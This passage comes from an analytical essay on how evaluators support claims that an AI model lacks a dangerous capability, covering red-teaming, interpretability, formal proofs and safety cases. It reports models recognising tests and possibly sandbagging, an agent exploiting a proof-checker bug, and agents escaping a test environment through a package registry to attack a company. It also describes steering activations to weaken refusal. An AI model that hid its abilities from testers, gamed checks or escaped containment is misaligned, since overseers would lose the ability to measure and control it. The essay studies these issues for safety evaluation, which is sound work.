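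Angell and colleagues take a different route to rare outputs. They push the model's activations in a direction that makes harmful answers more common, sample from this altered model, and correct for the change:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{altered}}(x_i)}\, h(x_i),$$

where $h(x_i)$ is 1 if answer $x_i$ is harmful and 0 otherwise. If 10% of the altered model's answers are harmful, and each of those is 1,000 times less probable in the original model, the estimate is one in 10,000. Angell's team could estimate probabilities of that size from 500 samples, where ordinary sampling would usually have found nothing. This is a good use of access to a model's internals, because it makes a behavioural test more sensitive without requiring anyone to understand the model fully. But the altered model has to produce the dangerous answer at least occasionally.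 Weakening refusal can do that if the model knows the answer and withholds it. It won't help if the obstacle is a difficult task that the model almost always gets wrong.

Neither method's forecasts were checked against what real users later saw. Williams and colleagues used a more direct simulation. They took real conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, removed the last reply, had the new model write its own, and counted the misbehaviour in 20 categories, including hateful content and deceiving users about tools. They then compared these forecasts with real use after release.

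When a rate changed by at least half, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts did no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same. The worst error was in predicting how often a model would use the web browser as a calculator while appearing to have searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues think the main cause was that the simulation did not match real conditions closely enough, probably because it generated replies through a different sampling pipeline from the one that serves users.

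An error of that size would be serious in a forecast of a dangerous capability. The simulation can also miss rare failures. By the same formula, a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Past conversations also include few determined attackers, and none using abilities that only the new model has. The simulation is therefore much better evidence of what ordinary users will encounter than of what the model can do for its most capable misusers.

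### A trial with 153 novices

Expert red-teamers can't easily show how much a model helps a beginner, because they already know what to ask and which answers to ignore. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited beginners for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 without the usual safety filters.

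The main measure was whether people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The interval makes a threefold increase in success unlikely, but it is compatible with AI either doubling or halving the success rate, so "no significant difference" does not show that the models don't help. In percentage points, a standard approximation from the same counts gives a range from about 10 points worse to 7 points better with AI. A developer could not use this result to claim that AI adds at most one percentage point. A trial would need roughly 10,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 7.6%.

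Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Other measures suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the cell culture task, 69% of the AI group succeeded against 55% of the others, just short of statistical significance. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing the results, the researchers also designed an analysis that pooled all five tasks. It estimated a 1.42-fold improvement on a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is probably the best single estimate from the trial, and it suggests that the help was modest.

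The participants may also have got less help from the models than other people could. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although much of the work involved judging things by eye, and people who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. This makes the trial stronger evidence about untrained novices, because the results reflect the difficulty they have in using AI well, but weak evidence about anyone more skilled. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. They also tested models from mid-2025, which newer models have since surpassed.

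### A network that held until the next model

A negative finding can go out of date quickly, as became clear in December 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on a simulated company network, the hardest this government body had built. Its earlier networks contained a planted weakness, but this one had none and had stronger security. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run (11 and 12 runs respectively). The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. The institute had spent five months building the network, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that they had expected it "to hold for a lot longer".

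Even a sample as small as 12 runs can distinguish models this different. Twelve successes out of 12 put the success rate above 78% with 95% confidence, and 12 failures out of 12 would put it below 22%. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures remain evidence about that model under those conditions, but they did not predict how its successors would perform. A statement that "current AI models cannot do this" would have become false as soon as the next model arrived.

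Gradual improvement can produce sudden jumps like this on long tasks. If an attack requires 32 steps and the model has to get each of them right, a model that is 90% reliable per step completes the attack 3% of the time, while one that is 99% reliable completes it 72% of the time. Other measures of the same models changed less abruptly. The security company Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 separate hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

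Evaluators can get earlier warning by recording partial progress. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier simulated attack of 32 steps. The AI Security Institute reported that the model completed the attack in three of ten attempts and got through 22 steps on average. Recording only the seven failures would not have shown how far the failed attempts got. In the biology trial, too, the step-by-step results were more informative than the completion rates.

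The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so their successes on the harder network show what the models can do rather than what the public product allows. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The runs therefore don't establish that the model could have broken in without that help.

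When the claim is that a model lacks a capability, the more worrying setup errors are those that hold the model back, because a broken tool or an impossible task produces the same clean record as inability. Testers can often check for such errors by confirming that a known solution works, but this is harder when nobody has planted a solution, as on this network. Until the newer models got in, GPT-5.6 Sol's failures might have meant only that the network was impossible to break into.

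### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell an evaluation from real use. A model needs this ability to hide a capability from testers and still use it elsewhere, so it matters for a claim that the capability is absent.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured this ability in 12 models. They showed each model 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked questions such as whether the user seemed to have a genuine need. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 at ranking evaluations above real use, where guessing would score 0.5. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial model families. The exact scores depend on the choice of transcripts, because every model rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that simple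 probes of models' internals could also separate test prompts from real ones in all six models examined, with scores above 0.7.

Ordinary tests may be even easier to spot than these scores suggest. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of those from each type of traditional evaluation and about 5% of real conversations. Most of the evaluation transcripts were recognisable from obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

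Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests and holds back on those. Of 10,000 clean attempts, only about 100 measure its real ability, and the upper bound on its success rate rises from 0.03% to 3%. If it recognises every test, the record provides no bound, however many attempts the tester makes, because they all sample from the wrong distribution.

Recognising a test is very different from deliberately failing it. Li and colleagues asked models directly whether they were being tested, and had to assume that the models answered honestly. They treat the results as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, and they did not measure whether models act on what they notice. A model that recognises a benchmark may also cheat and appear more capable than it is. Evaluation awareness therefore removes one reason for ruling out sandbagging, but it is not evidence that a model is sandbagging.

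More realistic tests help. In simulated conversations that Williams and colleagues built from real ones, rates of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. Dangerous capabilities are harder to test this way because real conversations rarely include requests for dangerous help. A model might also mistake a real attacker's request for a test and hold back, but it would be unwise to rely on that. Reading the model's internals offers a partial check, since natural language autoencoders have revealed signs of test awareness that a model never expressed in its answers.

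### Red-teaming, training and inspection compared

Red-teaming gives the most direct positive evidence, because testers have seen the system do the task. Its negative results look firmer than they are because they come with a number, but that number covers only attempts like those the testers made. Training reduces the risk that a model is holding back, but makes positive results harder to interpret. Inspection gives weaker evidence than either method that a capability is absent. Its main advantage is that it can reveal information the model isn't using in its answers, which shows testers where to test more intensively.

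| | Red-teaming | Elicitation by training | Inspection of internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What a positive proves** | The system can do the task under the tested conditions | The model can do the task after that amount of training, which may have taught the skill | The model represents the information, though it may be unable to act on it |
| **What a negative supports** | A success rate below about $3/n$ for attempts of the same kind | Attackers with similar data, methods and computing power would probably fail too | The tool found no signal in the places and forms it searched |
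| **Main blind spot** | Attacks nobody tried, and models that hold back when they recognise a test | Tasks that nobody can demonstrate or score, and models that resist training | Rare features, and dangerous abilities made of harmless parts |
| **How to measure error** | Confidence intervals, checks on the graders, and comparison of forecasts with real use | Recovery rates on models with known hidden abilities, and controls that lack the knowledge | Hits and false alarms on models that are known to have or lack the capability |

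## Proving a limit from the weights

Testing covers only attempts like those the testers made, while a proof could cover every input. A proof would therefore be the strongest possible support for a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

### One example against every input

Let $D(x)$ mean that the model gives dangerous help on input $x$. The claim that the capability is present is $\exists x\, D(x)$, "there is an input", and a tester can establish it by producing one. The claim that it is absent is $\forall x\, \neg D(x)$, "for every input, no". A list of failures establishes this only if the list is complete. (A complete list of features was meant to support statements of this form without testing each input.)

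Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, connect this asymmetry to Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no single procedure can decide, for every computer program, whether it eventually stops. Running a program for long enough will show that it stops, if it does, but no finite run can show that it never will. They extend the result to safety, showing that under mild assumptions no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether any input can make it misbehave.

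A better search method doesn't solve this problem. Kang and Kim consider an AI system that proposes attacks and a checker that tries each one, with a limit on the number of attempts. Every attack the checker accepts is real. But no matter how good the AI system is, it will fail to find an attack within the limit on infinitely many unsafe programs.

The theorem shows that no single method works for all programs, but we can still prove that a particular program is safe. The usual way is to find an invariant, a property that is true when the program starts, stays true after every step, and rules out the bad outcome. For example, a counter that starts at 0 and only goes up by 2 is always even, so we can know without running it that it will never show an odd number.

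A language model is in one respect easier than programs in general. If its weights are fixed and its input has a maximum length, there are finitely many inputs, and the model processes each one in a fixed number of steps. With a rule that always picks the most probable token, someone could in principle settle any exactly defined claim by trying everything. But a model with 100,000 possible tokens has

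$$100{,}000^{10} = 10^{50}$$

possible inputs of just ten tokens, which is about one short sentence. A computer that tried a trillion inputs a second would need more than $10^{20}$ times the age of the universe.

So if a claim of absence about such a model is true and exactly defined, it can in principle be proved by listing every case. But a useful proof must be short enough to find and check, and one that short may not exist. An agent that writes and runs its own programs is closer to Turing's general case, because its behaviour includes whatever those programs do.

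### Shorter proofs from understanding

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used knowledge of how a network works to shorten proofs about it. They trained 151 tiny transformers (the type of network behind modern language models), each with one layer and one attention head, to name the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. They used four numbers because that was the longest input for which they could feasibly try every case, of which there are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million.

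Each proof has two parts. The first is a general theorem that a certain calculation on the weights never overstates the accuracy of any network of this design. The second is that calculation, carried out on one network's weights. The proof is shorter when the calculation takes less arithmetic.

| Method | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
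| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check pairs and assume the worst about the rest | 2 million | 70.2% |

In these networks, the attention head gives about 3.4 times as much weight to a number as to the number one below it, and then copies what it attends to. Because the head's output is a weighted average, the team could prove that a network that answers correctly on certain simpler inputs also answers correctly on mixed ones. For example, to show that a network answers 50 for the input 12, 50, 31, 7, they only need to check inputs such as 12, 50, 12, 7 and 31, 50, 31, 7, which contain at most three different numbers. This reduces the arithmetic by a factor of about four million.

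The shorter proofs give weaker guarantees. The networks were wrong on about 13,000 inputs on average, but a guarantee of 95.3% accuracy allows nearly 800,000 errors. This may be good enough for average accuracy, which is what Gross and colleagues were proving. Their method works for any score that can be defined exactly, including the frequency of a forbidden output, but a single input may be enough to disprove a claim of absence.

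The guarantees are loose because the explanation leaves out parts of the network, and a proof has to allow for the most damage those parts could do. In these networks, one pattern explained nearly all of how attention depended on the numbers, and it was about 620 times as strong as the next, so ignoring everything else changes little in practice. But the network computes attention by multiplying several matrices. When the team simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the leftover errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the proof guaranteed nothing useful. In another case, two proofs made the same simplification and used about the same amount of computation, but one guaranteed 63% accuracy and the other only 0.0003%, because the second bounded the leftover error less carefully.

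This probably gets much worse in deep networks. If each layer can at worst double an error, the worst case over 60 layers multiplies it by $2^{60}$, about a billion billion, even if the errors mostly cancel when the network runs. Gross and colleagues suspect that this cancellation often has no short explanation a person could follow. A proof based on an SAE would face the same difficulty, since it would have to assume the worst about the whole reconstruction error.

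Follow-up papers on the method appeared in 2024 and 2025. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how the method can also test interpretability research, because a more precise explanation of a network gives a tighter bound.

### Better provers

AI systems have become very good at finding proofs. In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with versions for the proof checker Lean. Kang and Kim point out that searching for a safety proof is the same kind of search, because one proof that passes the checker is enough. An AI prover might find invariants or bounds that people would miss, and people would not need to be able to follow its argument.

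Even a better prover cannot find a short proof if none exists. The statement of a mathematical conjecture usually fits on a page, whereas a claim about a large model includes billions of weights. Training selects weights that work, and the shortest explanation of why the model is safe may not be much shorter than a list of cases. Better provers would therefore help most with networks that developers had designed or trained to have short proofs.

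The checker also has to be correct. In 2026 Lean's developers fixed several bugs that AI systems had helped find. An OpenAI agent had used one of these bugs to derive a contradiction in two different ways. This is probably the most manageable of the problems, since a second, independent checker can verify the same proof.

### Estimating rare outputs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, aims for something weaker than proof. Its researchers want to reason from a network's weights to estimate how often it will produce a bad output. Such an estimate can be wrong, but unlike a proof, it doesn't require assuming the worst about every unexplained part of the network.

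The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of what this could achieve. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then $10^{-18}$. Measuring this by running the model would take about $10^{18}$ samples, but someone who knew about the three conditions could measure each one separately, with about three million samples in total.

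Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several methods for estimating how often a model would rank a particular token first when given random text of a specified kind, such as tokens from Python code. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and ran each model about four billion times to find the true probabilities, which ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. They allowed each method only about 65,000 runs, so ordinary sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

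Some of their methods search for inputs that make the token more likely and then correct for the search, much as Angell and colleagues corrected for sampling from an altered model. Another method runs the model on $n$ ordinary inputs and splits each final activation into two uncorrelated parts, $a_i$ and $b_i$. Pairing every $a_i$ with every $b_j$ gives $n^2$ artificial activations, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the token:

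$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\#\{(i,j) : a_i + b_j \text{ produces the token}\}.$$

With 65,000 runs, this gives about four billion artificial activations. The method beat ordinary sampling, but the searches for inputs did better still.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that don't search for a dangerous input, because one may be too hard to find. Their example is SHA-256, a standard function that turns any text into a scrambled code of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find a text that gives a chosen code, but anyone can easily estimate the probability that a random text does, which is about $2^{-256}$.

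Recombining the parts works properly only if they are independent, and parts can be uncorrelated without being independent. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that for rare tokens this dependence mainly made the estimates too high. Their method splits a rare event into stages and multiplies the probabilities of getting from each stage to the next, so eight stages with a probability of one in ten each would give one in 100 million. On models of the same sizes, it was generally less biased than the older method, but the older method could score better when the scoring penalised underestimates heavily. An evaluator who wants to show that a capability is absent has good reason to penalise underestimates, since they give false reassurance.

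### Estimates without running the model

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), published by ARC, describes a method that estimates a network's average output more efficiently than sampling, without running the network. The method works only on untrained networks. The paper covers multilayer perceptrons, which are simple networks without attention, with random weights. The method starts with the known distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes the averages, variances, correlations and some more complicated statistics.

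On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions in some cases matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the computation. They did even better on rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,700 samples, one version estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. With eight hidden layers, however, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

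The method is harder to apply to trained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains that the method tracks the simplest departures from a bell curve, while training can make particular complicated ones important. A rare skill could easily depend on a statistic that the method ignores. In 2025 ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress on networks with two layers of weights where only the second layer was trained.

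ARC conjectures more broadly that every network has an explanation, roughly no longer than the network itself, that would let an algorithm estimate the network's average behaviour at least as well as sampling in the same time. The explanation would not have to be human-readable, but the estimate would depend heavily on it. In one of ARC's examples, the explanation suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the algorithm tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. It should then answer $100/2^n$, where $2^n$ is the number of possible inputs, because ARC's rules forbid assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. If the network always outputs 1 and the explanation leaves out the reason, the estimate is close to 0 although the true average is 1. In a safety evaluation, an error like this would make a common failure look almost impossible.

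The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to get good explanations by building them during training, recording each structure as it forms in the weights. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers, says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of this. Inspecting only the finished network also has a theoretical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can find certain planted behaviours, even with full access to the model. This result concerns behaviours planted deliberately, not those that arise in ordinary training.

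For large language models, researchers have more practical methods, but these still run the model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause a batch of answers at intervals while the model is writing them and group them, for example by the model's internal activations. They copy answers in sparse groups, drop some from crowded ones, and adjust how much each answer counts. The estimate is correct on average however they form the groups, so a poor reading of the activations makes it less precise but doesn't bias it. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of severe overuse of computing resources in 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, without needing access to the weights and with as few as 200 queries. Their probabilities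 apply to a distribution of prompts that they constructed, and real attackers would choose different prompts.

### What the proof would be about

All these results concern events with exact definitions, such as a wrong maximum, a particular token or a score above a cut-off. Nobody has a formal definition of "helps build a weapon", so a proof would have to use a proxy.

Wu and Hilton suggest using another model to define a behaviour formally. For example, "the model writes buggy code" could mean that GPT-4, when shown the code and asked whether it contains bugs, ends its answer with "yes". An evaluator could similarly define dangerous help as any answer that a chosen judge model would flag. This definition is exact because the judge is also a fixed program. But the proof would then have to analyse the judge's weights as well, and it would show only that the judge never flags the model's answers.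 The theorem would still be true if the model gave a user correct instructions that the judge failed to flag. ARC expects a model that is smarter than its judge to be able to find such answers. A developer who kept training a model until the proof succeeded might even be selecting for them.

Simpler definitions make proofs easier but less useful. As Wu and Hilton note, a developer worried about one particular token could just filter it out. A developer could filter out a fixed list of forbidden texts in the same way.

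A realistic claim of absence also depends on what people do with the model. One such claim is that novices succeed at most one percentage point more often with the model than with the tools of 2021. Whether this is true depends partly on what the novices do in a laboratory, which no theorem about the weights can cover. A user can also split a task into ten harmless questions and combine the answers with the help of a textbook. Each answer could satisfy the theorem even if the ten together provided the forbidden help.

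Even an exact and relevant theorem applies to a mathematical description of a system, and the deployed system may not match it. Kang and Kim discuss a July 2026 incident in which AI agents escaped from an isolated test environment run by OpenAI. They escaped through a software package registry, the only part of the environment that could reach the internet, and about 700 of them then attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had tested the environment but had not proved it secure. A proof would have helped little if its description of the environment had left out what the registry could do.

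Kang and Kim recommend that developers design a system containing an agent so that they can prove it safe before deployment, rather than build it first and look for a proof afterwards. For now, this seems more realistic for the software around a language model than for the model itself. A developer can define exactly what counts as an agent placing an order with a DNA supplier without a person's approval, and might be able to prove that the software never allows it. Such a proof would support the claim that the software controls what the agent does, but not that the model lacks a dangerous capability.

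## Weighing the evidence in a safety case

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model lacks a dangerous capability, so developers who make this claim have to rely on searches that found nothing. Such a search is good evidence only if it would probably have found the capability if the model had it.

### What a failed search is worth

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has some dangerous capability, based on the model's scores on related tasks or on what similar models can do. Statisticians call this starting estimate the prior. The evaluator then runs a search with 80% sensitivity and no false alarms, and it finds nothing. Among 1,000 models like this one, 300 would have the capability, and the search would miss 60 of them. It would also find nothing in the 700 that lack it. So 60 of the 760 clean results would be wrong, and the evaluator should lower the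 estimate to about 8%.

With a prior $\pi$ and a sensitivity $s$, the calculation is

$$P(\text{present} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s) + (1-\pi)}.$$

For a negative search result to lower the probability that a model has the capability from 30% to 1%, the search needs a sensitivity of about 97.6%. The evaluator also has to show that the search is that sensitive, usually by testing it on model organisms. A search with sensitivity $s$ catches all of $n$ independent cases with probability $s^n$, and $0.976^n$ falls to 5% when $n$ is about 125. To show the required sensitivity with 95% confidence, the search would therefore have to catch all of about 125 model organisms, or all but one of about 200.

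These requirements depend heavily on the prior:

| Prior | Chance left after a clean search with 80% sensitivity | Sensitivity needed to reach 1% | Model organisms needed, all caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 81% | 15 |
| 30% | 8% | 97.6% | about 125 |
| 70% | 32% | 99.6% | about 690 |

Two evaluators can agree completely about a search and still put the probability that the model has the capability at 1% and 32%, because they started with different priors. A safety case should therefore state its prior and justify it. The prior also tends to rise as models improve, so the same search supports a weaker conclusion about each new generation.

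No existing tool comes close to 97.6% sensitivity. AuditBench has 56 models, and a tool that caught the hidden behaviour in all of them would show a sensitivity of at least about 95%. But those models share 14 behaviours. If a tool tends to succeed or fail on all the models with the same behaviour, there are effectively only 14 cases, and a perfect score would show a sensitivity of at least about 81%. The best tool in that study succeeded in 58% of runs. If a search with that sensitivity found nothing, it would lower a 30% probability that the model has the capability to only about 15%.

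False alarms also weaken a clean result, though less than one might expect. If the search with 80% sensitivity also flagged half of the models that lack the capability, a clean result would leave about a 15% chance that the model has it, instead of 8%. The practical effect may be worse, since evaluators who see many false alarms will start dismissing real ones.

### Planted cases and natural ones

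All of this assumes that the search works as well on naturally learned capabilities as on planted ones. Smith and the rest of Google DeepMind's interpretability team left constructed model organisms off their list of settings they consider robustly useful for research. They thought it too easy to end up studying quirks of an artificial model that would not generalise. They don't reject such work, but they hold it to a higher standard.

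A developer usually plants a behaviour with a short period of extra training. A natural skill builds up throughout a model's training, from many kinds of text, and probably shares most of its parts with harmless skills. The natural skill could be harder to find because there is no recent, concentrated change in the weights. However, if the developer has trained the model to conceal the planted behaviour, that could be harder to find instead. It isn't obvious which effect is larger, and the answer may differ between methods.

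Even a modest difference between planted and natural capabilities would matter. Suppose a search catches 97.6% of planted capabilities, and three quarters of natural ones are just as easy to find. If it misses half of the remaining quarter, its overall sensitivity to natural capabilities is about 86%, and a clean result lowers a 30% prior probability that the model has the capability to about 6% rather than 1%. Testing the search on more planted capabilities of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

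Evaluators could instead test their tools on skills that models learned naturally, for example by checking whether a probe finds hacking ability in a model known to have it. But people know about these skills because behavioural tests found them, so such cases can't show how often behavioural tests miss a skill, and they may not show how well a probe works on the skills those tests miss. The best natural cases would be skills that evaluators failed to find in a model but someone later drew out of it. A public record of these cases would give a rough idea of how often past claims of absence were wrong.

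### Inability arguments

A safety case has to connect the results of a search to a decision. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual layout. A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as that the model cannot do a certain harmful thing. Evidence is something people can check, such as test results, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. An inability argument is that a system is safe because it can't do the harm. Goemans and colleagues wrote their safety case template for cyberattacks as an inability argument.

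For the claim that a model can't give a novice working help with a weapon, the argument might have these premises:

1. A novice would need the model's help with at least one of a list of steps, such as working out why a synthesis failed.
2. The test tasks are no harder than those steps.
3. The model fails the test tasks.
4. The evaluators drew out the model's ability at least as well as the people named in the claim could.
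5. The model fails by a wide enough margin to allow for better elicitation during the period the claim covers.

Test scores show only that the model fails the tasks. Specialists have to judge whether the list of steps is complete and whether the tasks are easy enough. The premise about elicitation depends on fine-tuning and on how well the same methods work on model organisms. The premise about the margin depends on a forecast. Inspecting the model's internals is probably most useful for the premise about elicitation, because it can sometimes reveal that a model is holding back.

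The argument needs all five premises, so strong evidence for one can't make up for another being false. If each has a 5% chance of being false, and they fail independently, there is about a 23% chance that at least one is false. In that case the model might still lack the capability, but the argument would no longer show it. Ten thousand more test runs would only strengthen the premise about failing the tasks, which may already be the most secure. Several searches for the same capability combine differently. Only one of them has to find it, so an extra search can make up for a weak one.

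The margin between a model's test score and the score at which it becomes dangerous is easy to neglect. Suppose specialists think the dangerous score is 60%, and a model scores 35% after the evaluators' best efforts. If better prompts and software usually add ten points in a year, the model would reach 45%, and the claim that it lacks the capability would still hold. If the developer also released the weights and fine-tuning added another 20 points, the model would reach 65% and the claim would fail. These figures are invented, but a real safety case needs similar ones. A test that records only success or failure can't measure the margin, which is one reason GPT-5.6 Sol's failures in hacking tests gave so little warning about its successors.

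A new model needs a new safety argument, and Lee's team explain that this is a bigger problem for AI than for older kinds of engineering. Engineers design an aircraft control system to a specification, and once they have validated it, the safety case mostly holds until the next design change. AI developers train a model first and then discover what it can do. A company that builds on another company's model may not know when the supplier changes it, so its safety case could describe a version that is no longer running.

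Lee and colleagues list mechanistic evidence, which comes from a system's internal workings, as one of seven families of evidence for a safety case. But they think nobody can yet explain the internals of large networks in causal terms, so arguments that depend on understanding each component can't fully apply.

### The biology judgement on Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic made a negative claim of this kind in November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. A claim about what the model can do therefore has to be true of both products, but a claim that relies on Fable's safeguards does not cover Mythos.

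Anthropic calls its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons CB-1 (helping novices make known weapons) and CB-2 (replacing the rare experts needed to make new ones). Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the previous version, Claude Mythos 5.1, had reached CB-1 but not CB-2 (*System Card*, 2026).

Anthropic therefore makes no claim of inability about known weapons and relies on safeguards, which it tests by attacking them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system for finding ways past its biological weapons filters. Anthropic built the system to match the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for such finds. This work is useful, but it can only show how well the filters hold, since Anthropic already accepts that the model behind them can help.

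Anthropic does claim that the CB-2 capability is absent, and it reached the same judgement about Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the model's system card, quotes results from an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to work on a difficult problem with the model's help. One problem involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another rare earths.

Some of the results suggest that Mythos 5.2 is a powerful assistant. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished in time without the model. Other results suggest that it falls well short of a rare expert. No team has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited papers that were only superficially relevant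 and overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic concluded that it was very good at literature review and computational analysis, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

The feasibility scores are the best evidence for the negative claim. However, the teams had serious practical problems with the software and tools that the model did not necessarily cause, so the exercise may have understated what a better-equipped team could do. This weakens the premise about elicitation. The time estimates are also graders' opinions rather than measurements.

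Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably hasn't reached CB-2, but complains that Anthropic did not make clear what result would have changed its conclusion. Without a clear threshold, each new model can look like a small step from the last, and no one can calculate the margin. Mowshowitz also doubts that this method would detect a sudden jump in capability in advance.

The biology evidence quoted in that review comes from people using the model and from specialists grading their work. None of it comes from inspecting the model's internals, which the review covers under alignment. This isn't surprising, because no existing probe or list of features can measure whether a model could replace a rare specialist. Inspection could still have helped answer the narrower question of whether the model was doing its best during the exercise.

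### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) begins its argument about misalignment, the possibility that models pursue aims their developers did not intend, with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the skills they would need to do harm without being caught. The rest of the argument has to allow for the possibility that this claim of absence is wrong. Anthropic lists as limitations that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes, that they may change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks.

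*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's guide to the 186-page document, notes that Anthropic set out the misalignment argument more formally than its arguments about automated research or about chemical and biological weapons. So the most formal argument is about what models are inclined to do rather than whether they can help make a weapon.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the misalignment argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July 2026. They agreed with Anthropic mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"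 and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as fairly lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it asked for no redactions. Their reasoning still fits the calculation above. If a search for misalignment had a sensitivity of only 20%, a clean result would reduce a 30% prior to about 26%. Reassurance therefore has to come from other evidence, which in this case was evidence of what the models could not yet do. This makes claims about inability more important than they first appear, and the reassurance they provide weakens as models become more capable.

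METR has also reviewed Anthropic's claims about AI that speeds up research and development. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report, METR did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. By November, the reviewers had much more access to private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A developer can be right that a model is safe enough even if it wrongly claims that the model lacks the capability in question.

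### How reliable inspection could become

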